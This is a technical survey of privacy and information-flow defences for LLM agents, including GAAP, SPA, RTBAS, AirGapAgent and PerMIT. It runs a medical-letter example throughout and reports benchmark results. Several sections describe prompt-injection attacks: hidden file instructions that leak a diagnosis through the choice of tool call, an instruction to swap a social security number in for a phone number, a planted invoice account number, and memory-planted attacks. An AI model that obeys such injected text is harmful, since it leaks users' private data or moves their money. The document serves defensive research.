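Friday's email is this kind of case. A checker that follows its instructions should block the email, and the assistant should then ask the user for consent. If the user agrees, FlowSeal authorises the employer to receive the records concerned. A developer would have to register the date and the diagnosis as separate records. Otherwise, consent to send the date would also cover the rest of the letter.

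### The case for a reasoning component

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that yes-or-no permissions are too crude for agents. It proposes Agent Access Control, in which a dedicated component decides how much to disclose and in what form, based on who is asking, their relationship to the agent, the occasion, the purpose, and the relevant laws and customs.

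They illustrate this with a confidential quarterly report. Alice, a senior manager, asks for a summary for a board meeting and gets one with detailed figures and client information. Bob, a junior analyst, makes the same request and gets an overview that omits the sensitive figures, masks client names, and describes the company's strategy in general terms. Refusing Bob outright would withhold information he is allowed to see.

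The same argument applies to Friday's email, since the user wants it to say something without including the whole letter. *Say Something Else* (2026) makes the related point that fixed filters cannot settle how much a message should contain and users can't list every sensitive detail in advance, so an agent has to judge how much information would satisfy the recipient. This is a serious objection to relying on labels alone, because a short list of readers cannot cover every reason for writing to an employer.

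Li and colleagues do not want the agent's main model to decide which disclosures are allowed, because prompt injection could manipulate it. But if the separate component that decides is also a model, it provides much less assurance, because developers can measure its error rate only on the cases they thought to test. The component also has to read the confidential material, which creates another copy and possibly another disclosure to a provider. Its rewriting can leak information too, since Bob can infer from even a vague phrase about new markets that the company has plans there.

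Giving a checker more context can also make it easier to manipulate. FlowSeal's checker is hard to mislead through conversation because it does not receive the conversation. It also does not receive the recipient's name, so it can check whether a message reveals something but not whether the recipient is allowed to know it. The component that Li and colleagues propose would have the information needed to determine that, including the requester's apparent purpose and history, but a dishonest requester can try to falsify both.

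Li and colleagues prefer a design in which a model interprets the situation and formal rules decide what to allow. The rules would be predictable, but they would act on the model's description of the situation, which could be wrong. Li and colleagues also write that the component would be fast and accurate enough for live use only if it were built deeply into the agent, which would weaken the separation they consider essential. Their paper proposes an architecture and reports no experiments.

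A more cautious arrangement would let a model draft the reduced message but have a fixed rule or the user decide whether to release it. A mistake in the model's draft would then usually not cause a leak.

*AirGapAgent* (2024) is an earlier attempt to use a model's judgement while limiting its exposure to outside parties. One model selects the minimum data for a task before any outside contact, and another holds the conversation using only that data. For Friday's message, the selecting model should pass on only the date. If the employer then asked for a medical reason, the conversational model would have none to give, however persuasive the employer was.

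In the tests, an attacker who misrepresented the situation extracted 50% to 60% of the data from an ordinary agent. AirGapAgent protected 94% to 98% of private data, depending on the model. It shared the data a task needed in 65.5% of cases with Gemini Pro, 79% with GPT-4, 83% with Mistral and 89% with Gemini Ultra. The Gemini Ultra figure overstates its performance, because the researchers also used that model to label which data was appropriate to share. All four models are now old, but the design still has the same weak point, because a bad selection of data goes straight to the conversational model.

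### Asking the user

The user seems to be the right person to authorise Friday's disclosure. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent make a decision from the authority to make it. If the employer's form requires staff to give a medical reason, the assistant learns what the employer wants, but the user has not consented. Restricting answers to yes or no, as FIDES does with its yes/no type, does not solve this problem. A single "yes" can release a whole document if the question is whether a draft may leave the company, so the software has to check that the person answering has the right to approve its release.

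Asking the user about every action would protect them only if they read every question. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks only when an action would violate a policy. Before each step, a second model or an attention-based classifier identifies the relevant parts of the history. The system hides any text with tighter restrictions than those parts, then checks the proposed action against the label of the remaining text. As in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, wrongly hiding a passage may make the task fail, but the agent cannot leak a copy of it.

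Zhong and colleagues tested this on 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping. Asking before every action led to an unnecessary question in 11 tasks. RTBAS reduced this to three with the second model and six with the attention-based classifier, and both versions failed to ask in four tasks where they should have. (The paper's written definitions of the two error rates appear to be reversed, so these counts follow its discussion of the results.)

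With the second model, the agent completed 40% of tasks if the user refused every request and 83% if the user allowed them all. With the classifier, the range was 43% to 75%. These figures are lower and upper limits and don't show what people would do, because no real users took part.

The approval request also needs to identify the right kinds of data, because someone booking a flight may be happy to share a card number but not a social security number. RTBAS identified exactly the right categories of private data in about 70% of actions with the second model and 57% with the classifier. In the remaining actions, even a user who read the request carefully could have misunderstood what they were approving.

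Users also make poor choices when the question is clear. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, and five of the questions included data the tool did not need. The researchers warned participants that the agent might ask for too much.

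No participant made the appropriate choice every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the data types. Oversharing was more common than withholding. Participants shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the items were needed, and still did so about 38% of the time when they recognised that the items were unnecessary.

These results come from imagined situations, and "appropriate" meant only that the tool needed the data. Refusing to give a tool a social security number it needed therefore counted as a mistake, even if the participant refused deliberately. Participants chose "always share" for 49% of health and fitness requests, more than in any other category except entertainment. But the recipients were services such as fitness trackers and a hospital booking tool, and people who would always share a test result with a hospital might never want an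 employer to have it.

Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict users' choices. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the roughly one quarter of requests where it was confident. Without any record of the user's earlier choices, its accuracy fell to 66.9%. The model would have granted 15.2% of the requests that users refused, which matters more than its overall accuracy when the requests are for medical information. Even a model that predicted every choice correctly would reproduce the user's habit of oversharing.

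The usual argument for such automation is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Zhong and colleagues assert that constant prompts have this effect, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on other systems. Neither group measured it in people using agents. The worry is plausible, but these studies don't show how many requests a day would be too many.

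Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions hold and grouping related actions into one request. They also want the interface to show what extra access an approval would grant and whether a less intrusive option exists. On Friday, the assistant could show the user the recipient and the exact text, "I will be absent next Thursday", and the software could then send only that text. This is close to Lampson's masking, except that the user approves the sentence instead of writing it. The approval should not extend to a later email with different wording.

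### What several permitted facts reveal

A user who approves each disclosure carefully can still reveal too much if a recipient combines them. Suppose the user approves a message telling the employer's personnel office about a brain scan on Thursday, and separately approves one telling the shift planner not to schedule any driving. A manager who sees both messages learns more than either one reveals.

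The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule. If the two facts are independent once it is known whether the user has epilepsy, then

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂,

where each L is how many times more likely the fact is if the user has epilepsy than if not. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the manager starts with a 1% suspicion of epilepsy, the scan has L₁ = 10 and the driving restriction has L₂ = 20.

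| What the manager knows | Probability of epilepsy |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 1% |
| Scan only | 9% |
| Driving restriction only | 17% |
| Both | 67% |

A rule that tolerated a 20% suspicion would approve either message alone, but should refuse whichever came second. The software could refuse the second message only if it remembered the first and recognised that the two belong together.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* acknowledges that someone could divide a protected fact among several messages, each of which passes the release check. FlowSeal's checker compares the protected records with one proposed message at a time and does not consider the messages the recipient already has. The paper similarly attributes the leaks that remained in the two-channel attack to individual messages that may look harmless. It mentions Anosy, which tracks the knowledge accumulated across releases,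 but FlowSeal does not do this.

Some revealing data may not look like personal information. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, observes that bare GPS coordinates can escape privacy norms because they appear to have no meaning. For example, an assistant may share the coordinates of the user's location on Thursday morning so that a colleague can arrange a lift, but anyone who looks them up on a map will find a neurology clinic there.

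A complete record of the assistant's messages would still leave out what the employer has learned elsewhere. A colleague may have seen the user have a seizure, or the user may have mentioned one months ago. The software would then underestimate how much the employer could infer from the next permitted fact.

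## GAAP: recording disclosures across separate tasks

GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) is an execution environment for personal assistants that keeps a lasting record of what an agent has sent and to whom. The record lets a disclosure in one task on Monday affect what the assistant is allowed to do on Friday in another task that shares no context with the first. It cannot include what a colleague happened to see.

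*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also trusts fewer parties than FIDES, which assumes that attackers neither control the model nor see its inputs. GAAP allows for an attacker who reads everything sent to the model, writes everything the model returns, and runs some or all of the services the agent uses. Even this attacker should learn only what the user has authorised. The company that runs the model therefore needs the user's permission to receive the neurologist's letter, as any other recipient would.

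Checking only outgoing messages does not give this protection. AgentPrivAudit, a system described in *AgentPrivArena* (2026), keeps an inventory of what an agent has read and decides whether each outgoing message can be sent, must be made more abstract, or must be blocked. But it gives every tool result to the agent unchanged, so if the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives the letter before the first check.

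### Following the diagnosis through GAAP

GAAP keeps private values out of the model's context by having the model write a plan, a short program that refers to data by name. An interpreter, which normally runs on the user's computer, carries out the plan and fills in the values. Users also have to refer to private data by name in their requests. In one of Stanley and colleagues' examples, the user should ask "Given my age, am I eligible to vote in the United States?" without stating the age.

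Suppose the user asks on Monday for the assistant to book the scan, and the clinic's form requires a reason.

1. The model receives the request and a list of the names in GAAP's private database, without the values. It writes a plan that needs an item called `diagnosis`.
2. The database has no such item, so GAAP asks the user whether to create it. The user agrees and types "epilepsy".
3. The interpreter looks up the value and attaches the label `diagnosis` to it. (Stanley and colleagues call these labels taints.)
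4. The plan passes the value to the clinic's booking tool. GAAP checks its permission database for the pair (`diagnosis`, clinic), finds nothing and asks the user, who allows it.
5. The form goes out, and GAAP writes the disclosure to its log.

Three stores now contain something about the diagnosis.

| Store | Entry after Monday's booking | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Private database | `diagnosis`: epilepsy | Supplies the value and its label |
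| Permission database | `diagnosis`, clinic: allow | Settles later calls without a question |
| Disclosure log | `diagnosis`, clinic, time, reason = "epilepsy" | Labels what the clinic sends back |

A call may go ahead only if the user allows every labelled item in it to reach the recipient. If r is the recipient, the condition is

permission(d, r) = allow for every d in labels(call).

On Friday, the user asks the assistant to fetch the clinic's booking confirmation and forward it to their manager as proof of the appointment. This is a new task with a new plan. Nothing in it mentions a diagnosis, and the text arrives from the clinic's server instead of the private database. A system that tracked data only within one task would treat the confirmation as a new document. GAAP instead consults the log and computes

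labels(output) = labels from this call ∪ {d : the log shows d sent to the service, and the service may return d}.

The confirmation therefore carries the label `diagnosis`. GAAP finds no permission for the pair (`diagnosis`, manager), so it stops and asks the user. Because of the log, its question can name the diagnosis. Without the log, a system could only ask whether to share the confirmation, and the user would have to remember what the form contained.

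The same mechanism covers files. If one task writes a social security number to a file and another task reads the file a month later, the contents still carry the number's label. GAAP does not inspect the text, so it would also ask about a confirmation that gives only a date and a room number. A written annotation that briefly describes what a tool does with its inputs can prevent such questions. For example, an annotation for a restaurant's ordering tool specifies that the reply may repeat the items ordered but never the password.

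The mechanisms described so far do not separate the date from the rest of the letter. If the plan had a quarantined model extract Thursday's date from the letter, the date would keep the letter's label, and GAAP would prompt the user to decide whether the manager may have the contents of the whole file. GAAP would save a "yes" in the permission database, and that permission would also cover sharing the diagnosis with the manager in every later task, unless the user chose to share just once.

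The user can avoid this by storing the date as a separate item, such as `absence_date`. GAAP labels a stored item only with its name, so permission to send that item covers nothing else. When the user confirms the new item, they see its exact value on the screen and in effect release it. GAAP can also search the user's files for a value and suggest it, but the user then has to let the model provider read the matching files. A user who wants to keep the letter from the provider has to type the date.

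### Decisions that depend on private data

GAAP also covers implicit flows, such as the cancelled company car that passed the check in FIDES. Here is a plan for that task, followed by an unrelated message:

1. Read the letter.
2. Ask a quarantined model whether the letter advises against driving.
3. If the answer is yes, go to instruction 4; otherwise, go to 5.
4. Cancel the company car.
5. Send a friend the bus times.

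The interpreter finds the first instruction that the plan must reach whichever way the condition turns out, which here is instruction 5. Every instruction on a path between the condition and that point takes on the condition's labels. The cancellation therefore carries the letter's label, and GAAP checks whether the employer may have that information. The bus message runs either way, so it doesn't carry that label and needs no permission for the letter.

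A blocked call can also leak information, as in CaMeL. GAAP lets the plan continue after a refusal and returns an error that carries the labels of the blocked call. If a later step depends on that error, GAAP checks the labels again.

This tracking has to catch every flow, so Stanley and colleagues designed a small planning language with only two kinds of instruction, tool calls and conditions. They also built Python-GAAP, a variant that accepts ordinary Python and relies on Pyre, Meta's type checker, to trace data. According to Pyre's documentation, missing type information is a common cause of missed flows. A single missed flow can let a private value out without the user being asked. Stanley and colleagues describe tracking in their own language as sound and complete. Their evidence is the simplicity of the interpreter and a set of tests, which is weaker than the machine-checked proof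 that Garby and colleagues have for theirs.

The labels also do not hide timing. If cancelling the car delays the friend's message by ten seconds, someone who knew the plan could in principle infer from the delay what the letter said.

### When the model needs to see the data

Some tasks require a model to read private text. A plan can send a value to a quarantined model or ask the planning model for a new plan based on an intermediate result. In both cases GAAP first checks whether the user lets the model receive the data. Label creep returns after a new plan, because every call then carries the labels of whatever the planning model has seen. If the user let it read the letter, GAAP would ask about the letter even when a call sends only the bus times.

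Requests to share data with the model make up a large part of what GAAP's users have to answer. Stanley and colleagues ran 100 tasks, 20 from their own test suite and 80 variations written by a language model. Without stored permissions, users had to answer an average of 3.8 questions per task, half of them about sharing data with the model. Stored permissions reduced the average to 1.5, of which 0.7 were about sharing data with the model.

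Stored permissions avoid more questions when tasks repeat, and four-fifths of the tasks here were variations on the rest. One early task led to 57 questions without stored permissions and seven with them, which is over a fifth of the total reduction. A user with more varied requests would probably see a smaller reduction, while one who books with the same clinic every month might soon see almost no questions.

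Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes the rules for each task, asked users only 0.2 questions per task and often decided without asking that a disclosure was safe. GAAP asks more questions because it does not let a model make that decision, so users may develop approval fatigue. GAAP's guarantee also covers only disclosures the user has not authorised, so it does not protect users who overshare, as most participants did in Wu and colleagues' survey.

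### Attacks, completed tasks and cost

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks with 48 tools, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks include ordering food, filling in a tax form and assessing the risks of a hip replacement from the user's laboratory results. They tried seven attacks on each task, but some attacks don't apply to some tasks. For example, an attack hidden in a list of discount coupons applies only to tasks that involve a purchase. They estimate that the attack applied to the task in 64 of the 140 combinations, so only those were real tests.

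One attack resembles the company car example. Text in a file tells the agent to call one of two tools, depending on whether the user has diabetes. An attacker who sees which call arrives learns the diagnosis, though neither call contains it. Another attack tells the agent to use the entry for the social security number whenever it needs the phone number. This fails because GAAP takes the label from the database entry, regardless of how the model describes the value.

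None of the seven attacks succeeded against GAAP. All seven succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent, five did against Conseca, and five did against an agent with a second model as judge. GAAP's rules exclude these disclosures, so its result mainly shows that the software follows the rules. None of the attacks exploited a wrong annotation or a user who approves requests too readily, and the tests mostly used permissions set in advance.

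On the same 20 tasks, GAAP completed two fewer than the unprotected agent. Conseca matched the unprotected agent, and the version with a judge completed one fewer. On AgentDojo, GAAP and the unprotected agent did about equally well. On AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks involve more unexpected turns, GAAP did 10% worse. In both benchmarks the simulated user approved every disclosure, so the scores reflect failures caused by planning ahead but not failures caused by refusals. The suite of 20 tasks did check permissions, and no task failed because labels had spread too far. That is encouraging, but 20 tasks are not enough to show whether labels would spread too far over a year of use.

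CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than either GAAP or Python-GAAP, and AgentDyn's developers reported that it completed none of theirs. CaMeL's fixed plan suits AgentDojo's well-defined requests much better than AgentDyn's, whereas GAAP can request a new plan partway through a task. Part of the gap on AgentDojo may come from the model, though, because Stanley and colleagues ran CaMeL with the older GPT-5 after CaMeL's results dropped sharply with GPT-5.6 Sol.

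GAAP's own failures often came from instructions written too early. In one task, a plan told the quarantined model to find the most recent email about resetting a password. The model chose one from an unsafe address, and the rest of the plan used that address without checking it. In another, the plan told the next planning step never to repeat a checkout, whatever the outcome. The shop then asked for a one-time code and a second attempt, but the agent never tried again. Structural problems like these affected about 4% of tasks, and misunderstandings that the unprotected agent avoided affected about 2%.

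The cost in time and money is much larger than the loss in completed tasks.

| | Unprotected | GAAP | Python-GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AgentDojo tasks | $6.68 | $21.96 | $35.88 |
| All AgentDyn tasks | $21.57 | $58.80 | $90.98 |
| Average time per task | 28 s | 188 s | 382 s |

This comes to about 51 cents per task with GAAP and 18 cents without protection. Most of the extra cost is for output tokens, because the model writes branches for situations that never arise and may write them again in the next plan. CaMeL's AgentDojo run cost only $12.38 with GPT-5, but the same number of tokens would have cost about $39 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Three minutes may be an acceptable wait for booking a scan that would otherwise take the user ten minutes, but it is a long wait for a bus timetable.

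### What GAAP has to take on trust

GAAP treats the user's request as public. If the user writes "Tell my manager I'm having a brain scan on Thursday", the model provider learns about the scan, and the words carry no label when the model copies them into the email. People naturally write requests like this. Both AgentDojo and AgentDyn put private data in their requests, so Stanley and colleagues could not use either benchmark to test privacy. They suggest adding software that removes private data from requests, which users would have to trust, or labelling the whole request and asking the user before sending it to the model.

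A request can reveal private information without containing a private value. For example, "Book the scan my neurologist asked for" reveals to the provider that the user is seeing a neurologist. The names of items in the private database are also public, and a name like `seizure_medication` reveals about as much as the item's value. GAAP lets the user reject such a name when the model proposes it. In Stanley and colleagues' threat model, the attacker also learns when the user sends requests and in what order.

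Annotations determine who counts as a recipient and which data a tool can return. Without them, GAAP assumes the worst case and might ask the user whether to share the entire contents of the file system with everyone reachable through the email server. Annotations let it ask about one file and one address instead. The published annotation for sending email identifies the recipient by the "to" field. If a mail tool also had a field for copies and the annotation ignored it, GAAP would not check the addresses of people who were copied.

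Stanley and colleagues expect volunteers to write annotations in the open, where anyone can inspect them, and compare this with the encryption library OpenSSL. But flaws in public code can go unreported, as the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL did for about two years. A correct annotation can also become outdated. If the clinic starts including the reason for the visit in its confirmations, an annotation that rules this out will remove the `diagnosis` label from text that needs it.

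The problem affects agents in general. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues point out that agents have to trust blindly that a tool's documentation describes its behaviour accurately. They propose analysing the tool's code, then running it in a sandbox that enforces a policy. This could verify an annotation for a tool that runs on the user's computer, but it would not help with code on the clinic's server, which the user cannot inspect.

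GAAP's annotation for the file system lets an agent save any private data there without GAAP asking the user. This is reasonable for a local disk, but many folders synchronise automatically with a cloud service, and GAAP would not ask about the cloud copy unless someone had annotated the folder accordingly.

The log includes only disclosures made through GAAP. If the user uploads the letter to an insurer's website by hand, or the clinic sends it to the insurer directly, the log has no entry connecting the insurer with the diagnosis. GAAP can still label the insurer's reply as coming from the insurer and ask the user before passing it on, but it cannot warn the user that the reply may contain the diagnosis.

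GAAP checks each pair of item and recipient separately, so it also does not use the log to work out what a recipient could infer by combining several permitted facts. A developer could use the log to build such a check.

GAAP protects only confidentiality. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant cancel Thursday's appointment, as long as the call sent only data the clinic is allowed to have. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with systems such as CaMeL, which restrict what untrusted text can make an agent do.

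### The log as another copy of the letter

A user can revoke a permission in GAAP at any time, and GAAP will block later calls that need it, but the clinic keeps the data it received on Monday. The user can check the log to see whom to ask for deletion. The log also includes one-time disclosures, which the permission database does not keep.

But the log also contains each call's arguments, including their values. When the assistant submits the form, the log gains a row containing the word "epilepsy". When it emails a letter, the log gains the letter's full text. If the user later removes `diagnosis` from the private database, the value remains in the log.

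*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this tension for audit logs in general. A complete log may contain the task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and the personal data it retrieved, which makes the log a valuable target for attackers. The paper lists possible remedies, such as encrypting selected fields, limiting who may read the log and for what purpose, and managing how long entries are kept. It also says that logs shared between several agents and organisations need further specification.

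GAAP could retain less than it does. To label the clinic's replies, it needs only a record that the clinic received `diagnosis`. The logged values let the user see afterwards what form the data was sent in, which is useful for accountability but unnecessary for Friday's check. A log without values would still reveal that the user has a diagnosis and goes to a particular clinic, but it would not contain the letter.

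Deleting the whole row removes GAAP's record that the clinic's confirmation may contain the diagnosis, so on Friday GAAP can only show the user the vaguer question about the confirmation. Stanley and colleagues note that the log can grow without limit and suggest compressing it or marking entries as unimportant or expired. They raise this as a storage problem, but it also affects the user's privacy. An entry can safely expire only when the recipient can no longer return the data, and the user usually cannot verify that.

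Old entries also make the labels less useful. GAAP assumes that a service's next reply may contain anything the user has ever sent it, unless an annotation rules that out. After a user has spent several years with the same clinic, a routine confirmation might carry 30 labels, and GAAP would ask the user to approve every label without a stored permission before forwarding it. Label creep would then build up over the user's whole history with a service, and starting a new session would not remove it.

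Protecting the log from attackers can make deletion even harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends logs that nobody can rewrite, because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. The user could not remove the word "epilepsy" from such a log either. A system could avoid this by encrypting each value with its own key, keeping the keys outside the log, and destroying a key when the user wants its value deleted. The row would still show that the clinic received `diagnosis` on Monday, and GAAP could keep labelling the clinic's replies.

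## SPA: keeping stored results away from the planning model

SPA, which Girrens and Wang designed, stores the results an agent has obtained, whereas GAAP's log records what an agent has sent. With SPA, a request on Friday can use something the agent looked up on Monday. Each stored result keeps its label, and the model that plans Friday's actions receives only a description of the result.

*MemLineage* (2026) also labels stored items, so that the labels persist from one session to the next. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, labels each entry separately to avoid label creep.

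### A complete plan before any tool runs

SPA handles each request in five steps:

1. A planning model receives the request, the user's earlier requests, a list of tools and the descriptions of stored results. It writes a complete plan.
2. The surrounding program works out which label every value in the plan will have and checks each tool call against the developer's policy.
3. If a call fails the check, the request ends. The planner does not learn why and gets no second attempt.
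4. An interpreter carries out the plan. It cannot add, remove or reorder steps.
5. The program stores every value that a tool or a quarantined model produced, together with its label and a description.

A plan can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch on a condition or repeat steps in a loop. The planning language has no arithmetic or text templates, so the program can determine from the plan alone which values each step uses and can therefore check the plan before any step runs.

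Each tool f has a ceiling for confidentiality and a floor for trust. A call s may use the tool only if

C(s) ≤ C_max(f) and I(s) ≥ I_min(f),

where C(s) is the combined confidentiality of everything the call uses and I(s) is the combined trust level, which is never higher than that of the least trusted input. Both include the label of any condition that determines whether the call runs. The cancelled company car therefore fails the check if the employer's booking system may receive only public data.

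SPA's check uses labels instead of values, so it would reject that plan whether or not the letter advises against driving. The rejection therefore reveals nothing about the letter, unlike some blocked attempts in CaMeL. Girrens and Wang also rule out second attempts because a planner could otherwise revise an unsafe plan until the check accepted it.

### An invoice on Monday, a payment on Tuesday

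Girrens and Wang use an invoice to illustrate the problem. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice, along with an instruction aimed at the agent. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

Monday's plan might open the invoice and have a quarantined model extract the amount and the account number. The program would then store something like this for the extracted details:

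| Part | Contents | Visible to Tuesday's planner? |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $1,200 and the false account number | No |
| Label | Private, untrusted | No |
| Description | "Payment details from the Acme invoice", the names and types of the fields, and a reference to Monday's request | Yes |

On Tuesday, the planner identifies the right invoice from its description. Its plan retrieves the stored result and passes it to the payment tool. Retrieval restores the label, and because the payment tool requires trusted input, the program rejects the plan before any money moves.

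The attacker's instruction fails because it never reaches a planner. The false account number is harder to stop because the plan does exactly what the user asked, and only the trust label prevents the payment.

But a genuine invoice would have the same label, so SPA would block that payment too. The user can get around this by typing the amount and account number into the request, but then the agent saves them very little work. The workaround succeeds because SPA trusts the request, and values that the planner writes into a plan take the request's label.

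### The letter on Friday

Suppose the developer has labelled the file tool's output private and trusted. On Monday, the assistant reads the neurologist's letter and books the scan through the clinic's tool, which is allowed to receive private data.

For Friday's message to the employer, the planner can take the day from the request and write "I will be absent next Thursday" without retrieving anything, and this email passes the check. If the plan retrieves the letter, whether to quote it, paraphrase it or derive a remark about driving shifts from it, the email becomes private. The program then rejects it if the mail tool's ceiling is public.

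If the user asks the assistant to look up the date and send it to the employer, SPA rejects that plan as well. A quarantined model's answer inherits the labels of its inputs, however short it is, and SPA has no rule for releasing it. A FIDES policy could make an exception for a date chosen from a fixed list.

Another difficulty is that the confidentiality ceiling applies to a tool regardless of the recipient. If the developer raises the mail tool's ceiling so that the user can write to the clinic about the letter, the tool can send the letter to any email address. FIDES avoids this by comparing the label with the actual recipients. In SPA, a developer could install one mail tool for the clinic and another for the employer, but this becomes unwieldy for a user with 50 correspondents.

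The problem also occurs outside email, as an example from Cai and colleagues shows. An agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and retrieves it on day 4 for an operations report. Internal reports often include confidential figures, so a developer would probably give the reporting tool a high ceiling. SPA would then allow the forecast in every report, regardless of who reads it.

Labels on incoming data have a similar limitation. SPA assigns each tool a minimum label for its output, so a file tool gives a bus timetable the same minimum label as the neurologist's letter. To protect only the letter, the developer would need a separate tool for medical files.

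SPA also sends the letter to the quarantined model without checking whether that model may receive it. Girrens and Wang consider a check unnecessary because the quarantined model has no tools. But if that model runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives the letter on Monday, whereas GAAP would have asked the user first.

### Splitting AgentDojo into conversations

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it cannot test whether stored results are useful or dangerous later. Girrens and Wang therefore turned its 97 tasks into conversations to create AgentDojo-MQ ("multi-query").

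The researchers drew a graph for each task by hand, showing which intermediate results later steps need. A program then cut each graph into two to five turns, cutting only where a result or condition feeds into a later tool call or answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote each turn as a natural request, and the researchers removed hints that a user would not have given. In one example, the user first asks the agent to find a networking event in the calendar and then asks for the invitees' email addresses.

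The attacker knows which tools the task requires, and the attacker's text is in place from the start of the conversation. The agent keeps its stored results until the end. AgentDojo's original checks then determine whether the user's task and the attack succeeded. Each configuration had 97 runs without an attack and 949 with one, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano.

| Configuration | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
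|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, flow checks off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo, flow checks on | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, flow checks off | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, flow checks on | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, checks off, planner sees stored values | 65.9% | 66.8% | 0.6% |

Planning in advance stopped nearly all the attacks without any flow checks. With the checks off, only four attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, all on one banking task. Three caused unauthorised transfers and one changed a password, and the flow checks stopped all four. On AgentDojo-MQ, the 0.2% attack success rate is about two runs. Two of the recorded successes were on travel tasks where SPA had already rejected the plan, so these look like scoring errors.

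These results provide little evidence about attacks designed to lie dormant in memory. Showing the stored values to later planners, which SPA exists to prevent, raised the attack success rate only from 0.3% to 0.6%, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks were not written to exploit memory in this way. The Trojan Hippo benchmark would be a much more informative test of SPA because it plants instructions in one session that take effect in another. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of up to 80% on this benchmark for agents without a defence, depending on the model and the type of memory.

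The planners could usually find stored results from their descriptions. They retrieved the right result in 95.4% of opportunities without the flow checks and 89.9% with them. These figures exclude turns where the earlier turn had stored nothing. Counting those turns as failures lowers the rates to 80.1% and 73.4%.

### The cost of integrity rules

With the flow checks on, SPA scored 24 percentage points lower on AgentDojo and 27 lower on AgentDojo-MQ. On AgentDojo, about 81% of runs reached execution without the checks, compared with 37% with them. Girrens and Wang attribute most of this loss to the integrity rule, which prevents data from an untrusted source from driving an action that requires trusted input. Many ordinary tasks need untrusted data to drive such actions, as in the honest invoice example.

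The drop therefore reflects the confidentiality and trust rules together. Girrens and Wang ran SPA with both kinds of rule or with neither, so the effect of the confidentiality rules alone is unknown. A developer who wants only to keep the letter confidential could set every tool's trust floor to the lowest level. SPA would then reject only plans that exceed a confidentiality ceiling, but it would also pay the false invoice. Garby and colleagues prove for their own language that a program can relax its integrity guarantee in a controlled way and keep its confidentiality guarantee, so the two can be separated in principle.

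The tests also do not include an ordinary agent that plans as it goes, so they do not show how many tasks SPA loses by planning in advance, before the flow checks begin.

The loss from the flow checks also varied between environments. On AgentDojo it was 35 points for travel, 28.6 for Slack and 25 for the office workspace, but only 6.25 for banking. The banking figure may be too low. AgentDojo counts five banking tasks as completed even if the agent does nothing, so those tasks could have counted as completed even when the plan was rejected.

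How much an integrity rule hinders an agent depends on what the tasks require. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent has to post a comment or upvote a post on a website, neither of which requires reading other people's text. Prudentia stopped every attack, required no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent with all four models.

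SPA's rule is also stricter than it needs to be. It applies the same minimum trust level to all of a tool's inputs, so an untrusted description line would block a payment even if the user had typed the amount and account number. FIDES can limit the trust requirement to the inputs that matter. Girrens and Wang suggest adding this to future versions of SPA, along with separate labels for the fields of a stored result and a way to raise the trust level after an explicit check, which researchers call endorsement.

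Jiang and colleagues' PerMIT system lets users endorse stored data. As in SPA, the planning model cannot read untrusted stored values. When the agent tries to use one with a tool, the program shows the user the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. If the user confirms, the value becomes trusted for that tool. On Trojan Hippo, no attacks succeeded when language models made the confirmation decisions, and between 0% and 10% succeeded when the program accepted everything.

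A confirmation in PerMIT applies to one exact value and one tool, whatever the task, time or other inputs. This is convenient when the user pays the same supplier every month. It could be a problem for medical data, because a diagnosis the user confirmed for an email to the clinic could later go into an email to the employer without the system asking again. APPA is stricter, since an approval covers only one exact call and does not change any label. Kravchenko and colleagues designed it this way so that nobody could reuse an approval for a different call. The user would have to answer more questions, but that seems the better choice for a diagnosis.

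### What descriptions and earlier requests reveal

SPA's planner writes the description of a result before any tool has run. Monday's description can therefore include the diagnosis only if it was already in the planner's input. But field names and descriptions such as "appointment details from the neurologist's letter" can still reveal as much as the item names in GAAP.

The user's earlier requests create a more serious gap. Suppose the user wrote on Monday, "Book the brain scan I need for my epilepsy." On Friday, the planner receives that sentence and could write "epilepsy" in the email to the employer. If requests count as public, as they do in GAAP, the copied word carries no restriction and the email passes the check.

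Labelling all requests private would not solve this, because SPA applies the request's label to every step of the plan. A message with the bus times would then be private, and the mail tool could not send it. A developer could instead leave old requests out of the planner's input and rely on the descriptions, but the planner could then handle fewer follow-up questions.

Failures can also reveal information in two ways that the labels do not cover. If a step fails while the plan is running, for instance because the letter contains no date, the interpreter stops, and a friend who was due to receive the bus times in a later step gets nothing. SPA stores results only after a successful run, so a missing description could also reveal the failure to the next planner.

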